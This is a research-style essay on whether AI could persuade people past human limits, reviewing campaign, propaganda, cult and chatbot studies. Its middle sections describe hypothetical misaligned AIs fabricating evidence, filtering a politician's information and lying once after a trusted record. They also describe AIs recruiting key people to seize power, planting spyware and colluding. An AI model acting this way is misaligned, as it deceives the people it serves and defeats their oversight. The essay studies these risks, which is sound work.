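Theory doesn't settle where the ceiling is, so sceptics rely heavily on the record of human attempts at persuasion. Election campaigns are useful evidence because they have money, professional staff and a clear goal. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, one group of voters receives letters, phone calls or a visit from a canvasser, and researchers later compare its choice of candidate with that of a group that wasn't contacted. Kalla and Broockman ran the nine new experiments with a door-to-door canvassing organisation in 2015 and 2016, increasing the statistical evidence about personal contact more than tenfold.

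"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) gives zero as the best estimate of campaign contact's average effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Kalla and Broockman thought the same was true of television and online advertising, though they had less evidence. Opposing campaigns couldn't have hidden a real effect by answering each message, because they didn't know which voters had been chosen to receive the messages.

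Campaigns did persuade people in other circumstances, as the pattern that Kalla and Broockman predicted and broadly found makes clear:

| Type of vote | Contact long before the vote | Contact shortly before the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General election | Some effect at first, which fades before election day | About zero |
| Primary election or ballot measure | Some effect, which may fade | Some effect |

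In a general election, each candidate has a party label, and by the last weeks voters have heard nearly all the arguments they will remember. In a primary, the candidates belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help voters choose between them. The result therefore fits the theory of vigilance quite well, since messages have some effect when people know little and almost none when they have a strong belief to check them against.

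Another exception was campaigns that ran experiments early on to find out which voters responded, then concentrated on those people. Kalla and Broockman's brief for campaigners, *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), reports that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. That could decide a close election, although it doesn't change the great majority of voters' minds. Believers in superpersuasion expect an AI to carry out a much more sophisticated version of this search.

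An average near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for such effects in a 2020 study that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, watching one changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, or roughly one point on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects were similarly small for Democrats and Republicans, for attacks and positive messages, and early and late in the campaign.

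The earlier calculation assumed that messages differ in their true effects with a standard deviation of 3 points. If professional advertisements all have effects of around one point, the real spread among them is probably much smaller, and an AI would gain very little by searching through a million similar advertisements. To gain more, it would have to find something different in kind from a 30-second advertisement.

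Companies can make money from advertising without changing any belief that matters to the buyer. *Book Review*, a review of Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*, quotes his explanation that many brands of toothpaste or milk are nearly identical. A shopper loses nothing by choosing the brand with the more appealing advertisement, and the company gains a sale. The reviewer agrees that this isn't gullibility, but points out that people who respond to small cues are also open to manipulation.

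Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, is similarly sceptical about AI. He accepts that chatbots can now persuade people in experiments, but he thinks that getting someone's attention in ordinary life is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The voters in Kalla and Broockman's experiments had a settled view and little reason to listen to another canvasser.

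### Nazi radio and schools

Campaigners in a democracy compete with one another, so the more worrying cases are governments that controlled what people heard. The online magazine UnHerd reports Mercier's view that most people were not persuaded by Nazi propaganda or Hitler's speeches. Two statistical studies allow a more precise judgement.

German radio carried little politics before 1929. From 1929 it carried news that favoured the elected government and gave the Nazis no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, it carried Nazi propaganda. These changes gave researchers something close to an experiment. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used the location and power of transmitters to work out where people could receive radio broadcasts, then compared places with and without a signal.

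They estimate that the government's radio broadcasts reduced the Nazi vote in September 1930 by 4.1 percentage points, from 22.3% to 18.2%. They also estimate that in March 1933, after the Nazis had controlled radio for five weeks, it accounted for 2.9 points of their 43.9% share. Both effects are small compared with the swings in German politics at the time, but the second is large for five weeks of broadcasting. Newspapers may have mattered less. *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide*, a chapter on the German press, treats the Nazi rise as a prime example of how little influence the mass media have, because many readers of anti-Nazi papers voted for Hitler.

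The effect of Nazi radio depended on what listeners already thought. Adena and colleagues measured its effect on how many Jews were deported before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them, and on how many people wrote anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. They measured older prejudice by massacres of Jews during the Black Death in 1348–1350 and votes for extreme nationalists in 1924. Radio increased deportations and letters most where anti-Semitism had a long history, and reduced both where it had historically been weak. Propaganda that only told people they could attack Jews without punishment wouldn't have reduced either, so some listeners must have heard the message and turned against it.

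Schools seem to have done more than radio. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used 1996 and 2006 surveys of about 5,300 people in 264 towns. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they chose one of the two most extreme answers on a seven-point scale for each of three questions about Jews. Among respondents born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. After adjusting for education and other differences, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended. The increase was greatest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914.

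Sceptics can point out that about nine in ten of the people who grew up with Nazi schools, youth groups and films did not meet the definition. On a broader measure, the average of seven questions, the generation born in the 1930s scored only 0.35 higher on the seven-point scale, or about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But the researchers measured these attitudes half a century after the regime fell, when Germany had spent decades teaching the opposite, so the share of convinced believers may have been much larger in 1945. Unlike effects that fade before election day, this one lasted 50 years, and it is the strongest evidence from human history that a patient persuader who starts with children can change attitudes lastingly.

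### Cults and nudges

Some evidence for a low ceiling comes from cults, which seem to provide the best example of persuaders taking over an adult's mind. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, which many people at the time accused of brainwashing its recruits. She followed about a thousand people who went to its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Roughly 90% of them didn't join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than 50 of the thousand were still members after that time, even though everyone had been interested enough to attend.

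Larger religions also struggle to convert people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that superintelligence would overpower human societies, but it concedes that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and official adoption, because adults' existing beliefs are hard to replace. It replies that an AI could start with children, or offer a god that actually replies to prayers.

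Nudges, which can work without changing anyone's beliefs, seem to be much weaker on average than they once appeared. A large review in 2022 put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations, which would place the average nudged person above about 67% of people who weren't nudged. Later that year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successful experiments and leave out failures. Their corrected estimate was 0.04, which would lower that figure to about 52%. They thought some nudges might still work well.

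DellaVigna and Linos avoided much of the problem by obtaining the full records of two American organisations that test nudges for governments. In 26 trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the organisations' own 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. Those trials seldom changed the default option, as an employer does by enrolling everyone in a pension unless they object, and defaults can have far larger effects. But setting a default requires control over the system people use, which is different from skill at persuasion.

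### The science of behaviour that never arrived

The psychologist B. F. Skinner expected much more than this. He had shown that rewards could shape animals' behavior in great detail, and he thought a similar science could shape whole societies. *The Psychologists Take Power* (Shaw, 2016) describes his hope that "technologies of behavior" would end famine, war and the threat of nuclear weapons. By 1964 his claims had attracted CIA money through the Human Ecology Society.

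Skinner saw Hitler's Germany as evidence that a government could control a population, although he thought its reliance on punishment was a weakness. He expected others to develop better methods, so he wanted his own culture to develop them first and use them well. He thought the main obstacle was people's attachment to freedom and dignity. *Skinner’s One Ring To Rule Culture*, a blog post on his ideas, quotes him as writing, "Our culture has produced the science and technology it needs to save itself."

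In *Bill Jackson's Shortform*, Jackson says that nobody since 1971 has learned to control human behaviour much more strongly than was possible then. He suggests that the reason is a shortage of data. A researcher can test a pigeon in a box thousands of times, but a culture has vastly more possible states and nobody can run it twice. He admits that he has not proved this explanation.

If he is right, Skinner's failure is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that AI companies can already reach almost a billion people through their chat systems. A company could compare a million conversations that used one message with a million that used another, which no behaviourist could do. Jackson draws a similar lesson from Skinner's claim in 1957 that people learn language through reward. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in a famous review that this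 couldn't explain how people produce entirely new sentences. Language models now produce new sentences after training on huge amounts of text, so Jackson thinks Skinner may have been broadly right in principle but had no way to make the idea work. But companies would not necessarily learn from more data about what people click on or say next how to change a commitment that almost nobody ever gives up.

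### Leaders and their moment

Believers in superpersuasion often answer this disappointing record by naming people who seemed to have extraordinary power over others. Sceptics reply that this power came mostly from circumstances. Carl Jung described Hitler as a mouthpiece for what Germans unconsciously wanted, which suggests that another man might have filled the role. Rasputin's influence at the Russian court depended on the empress's belief that he could heal her son's haemophilia, and he failed to win over the nobles who murdered him. Steve Jobs was superb at selling computers and phones but had no comparable influence on anything else.

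Looking only at famous leaders also makes skill seem more important than it was. Suppose 10,000 ambitious people each have a one in a thousand chance of being in the right place when a country collapses. About ten of them will rise to power, and historians will find remarkable qualities in all ten.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts that luck plays a part but doubts that it explains everything. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait. It could support many human leaders at once and put more effort into those who made progress. On the figures in the last paragraph, an AI supporting a thousand such leaders with independent chances would have a 63% probability of at least one success.

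This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can plan a rise to power, but it helps much less with the question of whether anyone could persuade almost everyone. By the election of March 1933, Hitler had the radio, had begun arresting his opponents and had suspended most civil liberties, yet his party won less than half the vote. Like most dictators, he took control without persuading almost everyone.

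### From "no human has" to "nothing could"

Failed human campaigns are relevant to how far an AI could persuade people, because the AI would replace only the speaker. The listeners would still be human, and every failed campaign is evidence about them as well as about the campaigners. But the record is much weaker evidence about the limits of AI persuaders than about those of human ones.

The case for a low ceiling depends on how much the effect grows as the persuader gets better. If good and bad advertisements have much the same effect, a cleverer persuader won't get far. But if success depends on finding the right argument, the failure of a thousand wrong ones doesn't show that the right one will fail. People do respond this way to some claims, since good evidence for a true statement can change a mind when slogans have failed. Nobody knows whether they would respond that way to a radical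 change they don't want. Studying human speakers can't settle it, because they all have roughly the same kind of brain and so cover too narrow a range of ability.

Critics of the sceptical view also say that most of the persuasion attempts studied were brief, impersonal and opposed by someone else. Deep canvassing is slightly longer and more personal. Canvassers ask people about their experiences, listen without judging and tell a story of their own. In a 2016 experiment with 501 voters in Miami, Broockman and Kalla found that a single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The reduction was larger than the average fall in prejudice against gay people in the United States between 1998 and 2012.

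Kalla and Broockman later ran three more experiments on the method, with 6,869 voters, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. In the first, on immigration, conversations that used arguments alone had no effect. Adding an exchange of personal stories to the same conversations produced an effect of only 0.08 standard deviations, which lasted at least four months. So the way people talk can matter more than the arguments they use, and the average effect of zero found in election campaigns doesn't apply to all persuasion. But the effect here is still far too small to suggest that ten minutes with a better talker would transform anyone's views.

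Longer relationships may be more persuasive. Daryl Davis, a Black musician, befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan, and some of them left it. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* doubts that he persuaded them mainly with rational arguments. An AI could maintain such friendships with millions of people at once. But the stories about Davis concern the people who changed. Without a count of those who met him and stayed in the Klan, nobody can say how often the approach works.

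The largest effects come from experiments on obedience. In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that an experimenter had told 40 men to give a stranger in another room increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. Although the shocks were fake, 26 of the men continued to the highest setting, marked 450 volts. The experimenter offered almost no argument, but he wore a lab coat, worked at a famous university and kept telling them to go on. Most people would have predicted that the men would refuse. Their obedience shows that being wary of arguments doesn't guarantee that people will refuse an authority's order.

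Obedience also fell sharply when the setup changed. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the men continued to the highest shock. When two other people, secretly working for Milgram, refused first, only 4 out of 40 men continued to the end. A persuader who wants nearly everyone to comply would have to deal with the people who refuse early, because others will see them refuse.

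The human record is therefore strong evidence that short messages from strangers can do little to persuade people who have already made up their minds. It includes no persuader who had known each member of a population for years, had almost always given them good advice, and was talking to all their friends. Churches and totalitarian states came closest, but priests forget what people tell them, and party officials have too many people to watch.

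## The view that trust and reach matter more than skill at argument

A third group of writers accepts most of what the sceptics say about listeners, including that people check who is speaking and are rarely persuaded by a stranger with a clever argument. But they argue that an AI someone uses every day is not a stranger to her. If it has given her good advice for years, her usual checks on competence and good intentions will work in its favour, and it may need no better arguments than an ordinary colleague would.

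*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026, explains in detail how this could work. Its author has run role-playing exercises based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems become extremely capable within a few years. Players have to decide how persuasive the AIs are when those AIs do every remote job better than people and speed up AI research a hundredfold. The author thinks most players guess too low because they tend to picture a salesman. For simplicity, the post assumes the AI is trying to make people believe particular false things, perhaps because a foreign state tampered with its training.

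### The trusted adviser

The post's main example is a busy politician whose AI is trying to turn her against a longtime adviser. She once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. Her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, her approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping her recover. Since then she has listened when it disagrees with her.

Now it tells her that the adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank publishes graphs suggesting that his foreign policy advice was consistently wrong. Voters send angry emails about an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for the evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available. She doesn't know that an AI fabricated the think tank's report and wrote some of the emails.

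The politician in this story trusts the AI largely because of its record. The cost of the repairs showed that its warning about the bill was right, but she can't check a claim about her adviser's loyalty in the same way. She trusts the AI on the second kind of question because it did well on the first, which is reasonable unless the AI treats the two differently. If it gave 490 good answers out of 500 and plans to lie once, about the decision that matters most to it, its record looks the same as an honest adviser's until it lies. The AI has to succeed only occasionally, so she would have to be alert every time.

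The politician also gains by believing the AI, because checking everything takes time and she would fall behind rivals who simply follow good advice. The AI can present almost any request as good for her voters and her re-election, and it knows her well enough to fit the request to what she already thinks. According to the post, a person's own effort to find the truth is the hardest thing for an AI to overcome, but most officials will probably make little effort.

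The AI also controls much of what she reads. It decides which articles, emails and reports deserve her attention and summarises the rest. The author suspects that this influence seldom requires an outright lie, since the AI can emphasise some true facts and omit others. If someone who is losing his job because of the false belief walks into her office and tells her so, she hears one argument after seeing many for the other side, and she probably goes on with her day.

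Finally, several sources seem to confirm the accusation. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that her adviser is disloyal. She then hears accusations from six sources, each of which would accuse him 70% of the time if he were disloyal and 30% of the time if he were loyal. If the six are independent, their agreement should raise her estimate to about 95%. If they all got the story from the same AI, they count as one source, and her estimate should rise only to about 21%. To know which figure is right, she would have to trace each accusation to its origin, and she would probably ask the AI to do that.

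The author thinks such an AI could persuade most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dismissing a loyal adviser, but not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that it would need the stronger power to achieve its goals. Persuading people to change their lives radically and permanently would fall between these two in difficulty, and would probably be much harder than persuading them to dismiss an adviser. People part with advisers all the time, so the politician would need to believe only a few false facts to do something that already seems normal to her.

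The story also assumes that people in power will use AI for this sort of work, which they have already begun to do. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would add the AI model Grok to its network, alongside Google's. A Canadian politician campaigning against job losses from AI, or his staff, used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions. In Britain, police supported a ban on an Israeli football club's supporters by citing an earlier match that an AI tool had invented. The police relied on the AI without checking, as the post predicts, but other people found the mistake and the chief constable left his job.

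### Earlier versions of the view

LessWrong's index of posts on *AI Persuasion* lists two early statements of related ideas, by Daniel Kokotajlo (November 2020) and Beth Barnes (December 2021). Kokotajlo wrote about tools that help people persuade each other, including some that analyse an audience, some that choose what appears in its news feed, and some that coach a human speaker using everything known about the listener. He thought selecting true stories in a biased way was probably a bigger problem than inventing false ones. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, but pointed out that even a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would matter a great deal. He also imagined a message that makes its target switch sides at once, but presumed it wouldn't work on humans.

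Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, attributed the disappointing campaign results that sceptics cite to very short contact, since a canvasser gets only a few minutes with each voter. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, although good data are hard to find. A campaign can't provide every voter with a charismatic, opinionated companion, but a company with a good enough AI could come close. An AI might therefore change many people's opinions without being any better at persuasion than a human.

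Barnes described three systems and estimated the chance that each would be possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods:

| System | What it does to about half of the people who use it | Her estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companion | After some months, they have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
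| Assistant | They turn to it before their friends for advice, and let it filter their news | 30% |
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for the next few days, even after a warning that it may lie | 15% |

She called these numbers "very made-up". AI companions and assistants now exist, but nobody has shown that either has such an effect on half of its users. She also calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI and report what they thought afterwards. Training the AI on those reports would teach it what changes people's stated opinions, which may differ from the beliefs they act on.

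Her most useful point is that a persuader only needs people to trust it enough to come back before the effect of the last conversation wears off. It doesn't have to change their minds permanently in one conversation. If a conversation moves people by 8 points on the agreement scale and half the effect is left after a month, monthly conversations that each add another 8 points would level off at a total of 16 points. Weekly conversations would level off at about 50.

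The effects of real conversations are unlikely to add up this neatly, because the persuader uses its best material first and the listener gets used to it. In one experiment, the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while human persuaders did not. But such experiments don't give an AI years to become useful to someone, and Barnes's assistant relies on that usefulness.

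The blogger Dynomight also came to take AI persuasion more seriously after thinking about time and trust. A footnote in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* lists the points Dynomight had previously missed: people are very persuadable, the AI would be everywhere, it could be completely honest, giving it up would be painful, and everyone else would be using it. Honesty removes an obvious defence. Someone who catches her AI lying has a reason to stop listening, but she doesn't have that reason if it openly says what it thinks she should do and is usually right.

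### Enough people

An AI seeking power might not need many people to trust it, even though trust in an adviser can spread widely. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that winning over a few well-placed people would be enough. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the army needed, and an AI with that much power could order people to build the machines that would eventually replace them. Modern surveillance would also make it easier to check that subordinates obeyed.

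The leader of an AI company would be an especially valuable convert. The company's models write code that runs almost everywhere, so whoever controlled them could hide spyware in other people's systems. According to the essay, such leaders would probably be easier to win over than most people, because they already believe AI will turn out well and are proud of what they have made.

An AI's chance of success depends heavily on how many people it must persuade and whether it can choose them. For example, each person it approaches might have a 5% chance of agreeing to help, independently of the others.

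| What the AI needs | Chance of getting it |
| --- | --- |
| One particular person | 5% |
| Any one of 200 people | Over 99.99% |
| One person in each of five jobs, with 20 candidates for each job | 11% |
| One person in each of five jobs, with 100 candidates for each job | 97% |
| Five members of a committee of nine | About 1 in 30,000 |
| Half of a million voters | Practically zero |

A persuader that fails 95% of the time can't get almost everyone to agree, but it can still be almost certain to find a helper if many different people could fill that role. So the failure of campaigns and cults to convert most people is weak evidence about whether an AI could recruit enough people to gain power.

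But approaching many people is risky. Of 200 people, about 190 would refuse. If each of them had a 2% chance of reporting the approach, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one did. An AI could reduce this risk by starting with harmless requests and asking more only of people who seemed willing, but this would take time, and the AI would learn less about who would agree to the real request.

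A commenter on the essay imagines a less conspiratorial scenario, in which a likeable AI that isn't especially clever brings together talented people who are unhappy with the world and wouldn't otherwise cooperate. Five people with different skills who all trusted the same AI could do a lot, and some of them might seek power on its behalf without any encouragement. Many human leaders have brought people together in this way.

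The friend debating the essayist compares power to an efficient market. In a stock market, easy profits disappear because somebody has already taken them. Ambitious people have sought power for thousands of years, so any easy route to it should already have rivals guarding it. The essayist replies that this market often fails in bad times, since revolutions are common and some dictators have kept power until they died. Even so, the friend's argument makes it likely that an AI would face opponents with AI systems of their own. Another commenter thinks that if AI gave everyone similar powers of persuasion, more people would compete for power and it might spread out.

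As Hitler's rise showed, though, taking power doesn't require most people's consent. The argument about persuading a few people is therefore a reason to worry about takeover. For it to also support the prediction that almost everyone would accept a radical change, the AI would have to be able to use its new power to win them over. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and factories would also have to keep far more than a handful of them on its side.

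### Whether deference counts as persuasion

A commenter on the post about the politician found it odd that a post about extremely persuasive AIs didn't depend much on their skill at persuasion. He preferred to describe the problem as a temptation to defer to AI on every question of strategy because it is so competent. The author largely agreed, saying that the AI might not need to be that good at persuasion if it had earned people's trust and controlled what they saw.

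The commenter is right about the name, and the distinction matters in practice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, measured how AI does against skilled human persuaders. But an AI's influence also depends on whether people defer to it, so it could have great influence despite doing badly in such a contest, or little influence despite winning every debate.

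Deference usually has limits, too. A patient may take whatever dose her doctor prescribes but ignore his opinion on whether she should have another child, because she regards that decision as her own. Similarly, someone who trusts an AI about budgets because it has been right about them for ten years may not trust it about how she should live. Some people do defer on such questions, as when they accept a spouse their parents chose. But they usually live among others who do the same, and their parents have a stake in how the marriage turns out.

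An honest AI could also mislead people who defer to it. A developer might train an AI in philosophy by having philosophers rate its arguments. This rewards the AI for convincing philosophers, whether or not its arguments are correct. People have no agreed way to check answers to moral questions, so an honest AI could lead millions of them to the same mistake.

### Human advisers and rival AIs

The same commenter compared AI with the technical advisers politicians have always had, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. These advisers have real influence, but he wouldn't call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. He expected much the same from AI unless events became too complicated for leaders to follow even with help from advisers who disagreed with each other.

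The post's author replied that a dishonest human adviser struggles to influence many decision-makers, who still do nearly all the important thinking themselves. They ask whether the adviser's claim is true and what the adviser stands to gain, and they talk to people who disagree. A strong AI would take over much of that thinking because it would act as secretary, researcher and adviser at once. The commenter accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI that advanced. The two therefore disagreed more about how capable the AI would be than about how people behave.

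The reply about numbers seems the stronger of the two. If one minister has a bad adviser, another minister probably has a different adviser, and the two advisers' mistakes partly cancel out. If both ministers consult the same model, they make the same mistake at the same time. For this reason, the post recommends that governments avoid giving their AI systems a large shared memory, which would help copies of a model coordinate what they say.

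Competition among AIs could provide another check. If a second AI wanted to expose the first one's lies, and people trusted both equally, the politician might learn the truth about her adviser. But according to the post, the two AIs might collude even if their goals differed. The second might also never see the first one's work unless somebody had built a system that gave it access.

Even if the two AIs argued in front of her, she might not end up believing the right one. She could distrust both, pick a favourite, or dismiss the disagreement as the kind of mistake AIs sometimes make. She could also set up a procedure for settling such disputes, and researchers are studying how debates between AIs could serve this purpose. The author expects people who come to distrust AI to fall behind those who don't.

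Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is more hopeful that distrust will protect people. He thinks people will come to trust models less if the models make up facts, and that pessimists have to assume this loss of trust never happens. It probably does happen when mistakes are frequent and visible, as with the football match that never took place. Distrust would protect people much less against an AI that was almost always right and lied once.

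A rival AI should be more effective against a proposal for radical change than against the lie about the adviser. When two AIs disagree about the adviser, the politician still has to decide whether to keep him. Someone considering a permanent change to her own life can stay as she is. People tend to reject what they are unsure about, so the rival wouldn't have to win the argument to stop her, only leave her in doubt. This protection would fail if the AIs all recommended the change, whether because they were colluding, because they shared a mistake from similar training, or because the change really was good.

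### What long contact with AI does to people

If relying on an AI makes people easier to influence, heavy users should already show some sign of it. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

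The average participant spent only about five minutes a day with the system, far less than a devoted user would. A companion study of nearly 40 million ChatGPT conversations found that emotional use was rare and came mostly from a small group of heavy users. Together, the studies suggest that only a minority of users became strongly attached.

In late 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues reported a broader effect from experiments with 3,532 participants in all. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with users. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no clear benefit to their mental or social health. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the design caused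 the difference. The shift was in how ordinary volunteers felt about AI, not in whether they would do what it proposed.

Another experiment from late 2025 did measure compliance. Researchers studying romance scams, in which a criminal befriends someone online before asking for money, had participants exchange messages with human operators or an AI agent for a week without knowing which was which. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the humans. The study was small, more than half the participants didn't comply with the AI's request, and agreeing to a harmless request from a new friend is a much smaller step than changing one's life. Still, the result supports Barnes's claim that an AI can win trust through ordinary friendly conversation, cheaply enough to talk to millions of people.

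The most alarming reports concern people who develop delusions while talking to chatbots, a phenomenon the press has called "AI psychosis". In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares equal roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But the World Health Organization estimates that about 0.45% of adults have schizophrenia. ChatGPT's users would therefore include many people with psychotic symptoms even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and OpenAI's 0.07% figure can't show how many cases it caused or made worse.

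*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats these cases as clear evidence that existing AI can "hack" people. Some users have wrecked their lives just to feel important, and the essay lists romantic love, religious awe and intellectual pride among the desires AI can exploit. It grants that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect more ordinary people. *my brush with superhuman persuasion* disagrees and argues that causing psychosis in people prone to it is a different problem from superhuman persuasion, even if AI does it much more often than anything before. In *abramdemski's shortform*, abramdemski warns readers not to assume it happens only to other people, and wonders how many hours of AI chat a day are safe.

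The sceptical reading fits the numbers better so far. Persuasion also differs from delusion because a persuader chooses the belief. Barnes noted that brain damage can convince people that impostors have replaced their family, but that causing a belief of one's own choosing looks much harder. She suggested that beliefs about whom to trust may be an exception, because they may be close to the ones that go wrong naturally, which might help to explain cults. If so, an AI could use the same weakness to become a person's main source of advice, and then persuade that person of other things in the ordinary way.

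In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with the company's model, Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in roughly 1 conversation in 1,300, and a severe risk of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. These figures count conversations that could do harm, and most of them probably didn't. Milder forms of risk were much more common. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others, so a company that trained its models on user ratings could make the problem worse without intending to.

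A small share of users can sometimes get a company to change course. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. The model didn't have to prompt them. But their success was temporary. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it withdrew the model from ChatGPT the following month despite new protests. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also observes that the engineers and security experts an AI would most want as allies seem unusually resistant to such attachment.

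## How much an AI would need to understand about people

The three views of superpersuasion differ in how much an AI would need to understand people. An adviser whom people already trust can influence them without knowing them especially well, but an AI that had to find the one argument that would move a stranger would need to know far more. "Understanding" can also mean several abilities that don't always go together.

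A general theory describes what tends to persuade people. Many fundraisers, for example, believe that a photograph of one hungry child brings in more money than a statistic about a million. A model of an individual predicts how one particular person will respond. A daughter may know that her father never buys from anyone who calls him by his first name, even though her mother finds the same habit charming. Trial and error finds what works without explaining why. An online shop can show half its visitors a green button and half a red one, then keep whichever sells more.

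Arguments that enough intelligence could persuade almost anyone mostly assume that the AI can model individuals. It would need such a model to simulate someone and search for the best message, or to lead them by small steps. The argument from adversarial inputs relies more on trial and error, since an attacker can find a strange input that works without knowing why it does.

Sceptics can accept that an AI could have all three abilities, but they think understanding is worth little, because a person who distrusts the speaker or is sure of her own view will reject even the best message. If trust and reach matter most, an AI needs less understanding than the other two views suggest. The AI in the story of the politician knows her well, but much of its influence comes from having been right about the infrastructure bill. Barnes's idea of paying for 30 million conversations and training on people's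 reports is large-scale trial and error.

### Predicting how a life turns out

The best-known test of how well anyone can predict individuals is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues published in 2020. It drew on a study of thousands of American families with a child born around 2000. Researchers had collected 12,942 pieces of information about each child between birth and age nine, from family income to teachers' reports. The organisers gave 160 teams this information and the school grades of 2,121 of the children at age 15, and asked them to predict the grades of the others. The teams also tried to predict five other outcomes, including eviction and the loss of a job.

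The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for someone who predicts the average for every child and 1 for someone who is always right. The best score for grades was 0.19, which means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than from predicting the average every time. Scores for the other outcomes were low too. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, warns against comparing these scores across outcomes, partly because some events were much rarer than others. About 21% of the families in the training data had experienced a layoff, but only 6% had experienced an eviction.

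To find out what the algorithms had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error of any set of predictions into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences among people who look identical in the data. Learning error comes from misjudging the average of such a group. Suppose three children have identical records but get grades of 2, 3 and 4. The best possible prediction for all of them is 3, which gives an average squared error of 0.67. Predicting 2.8 raises the average to 0.71, and the extra 0.04 is learning error.

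A more intelligent forecaster can reduce learning error, but reducing the rest of the error requires better information. The interviews suggest what information was missing. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last round of data collection her father died and her mother became depressed, and Bella later dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school from the family's basement for one term, often playing video games, and his grades averaged 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of the four options, but the survey had no way to record that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

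More questions wouldn't necessarily have helped, because each new question makes it harder to learn the average outcome for any particular combination of answers. If all 12,942 items had been yes-or-no questions, the possible combinations would have far outnumbered all the people who have ever lived. An expert who knew which few facts matter could avoid this problem, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone knows this about the course of a life. A superintelligence might work it out, which would give it a much better general theory of people than any that exists. But it still couldn't have learned from Bella's records at age nine that her father was about to die.

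A persuader has some advantages over these forecasters. It doesn't have to predict six years ahead, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest that predictions over very short periods, such as a day, may be more accurate. If Bella had talked to an AI companion, it would probably have heard about her father's death the week it happened. The Challenge is therefore good evidence against an AI planning someone's whole route to a radical decision decades in advance, but weak evidence against one that only needs to guess how that person will react to its next remark.

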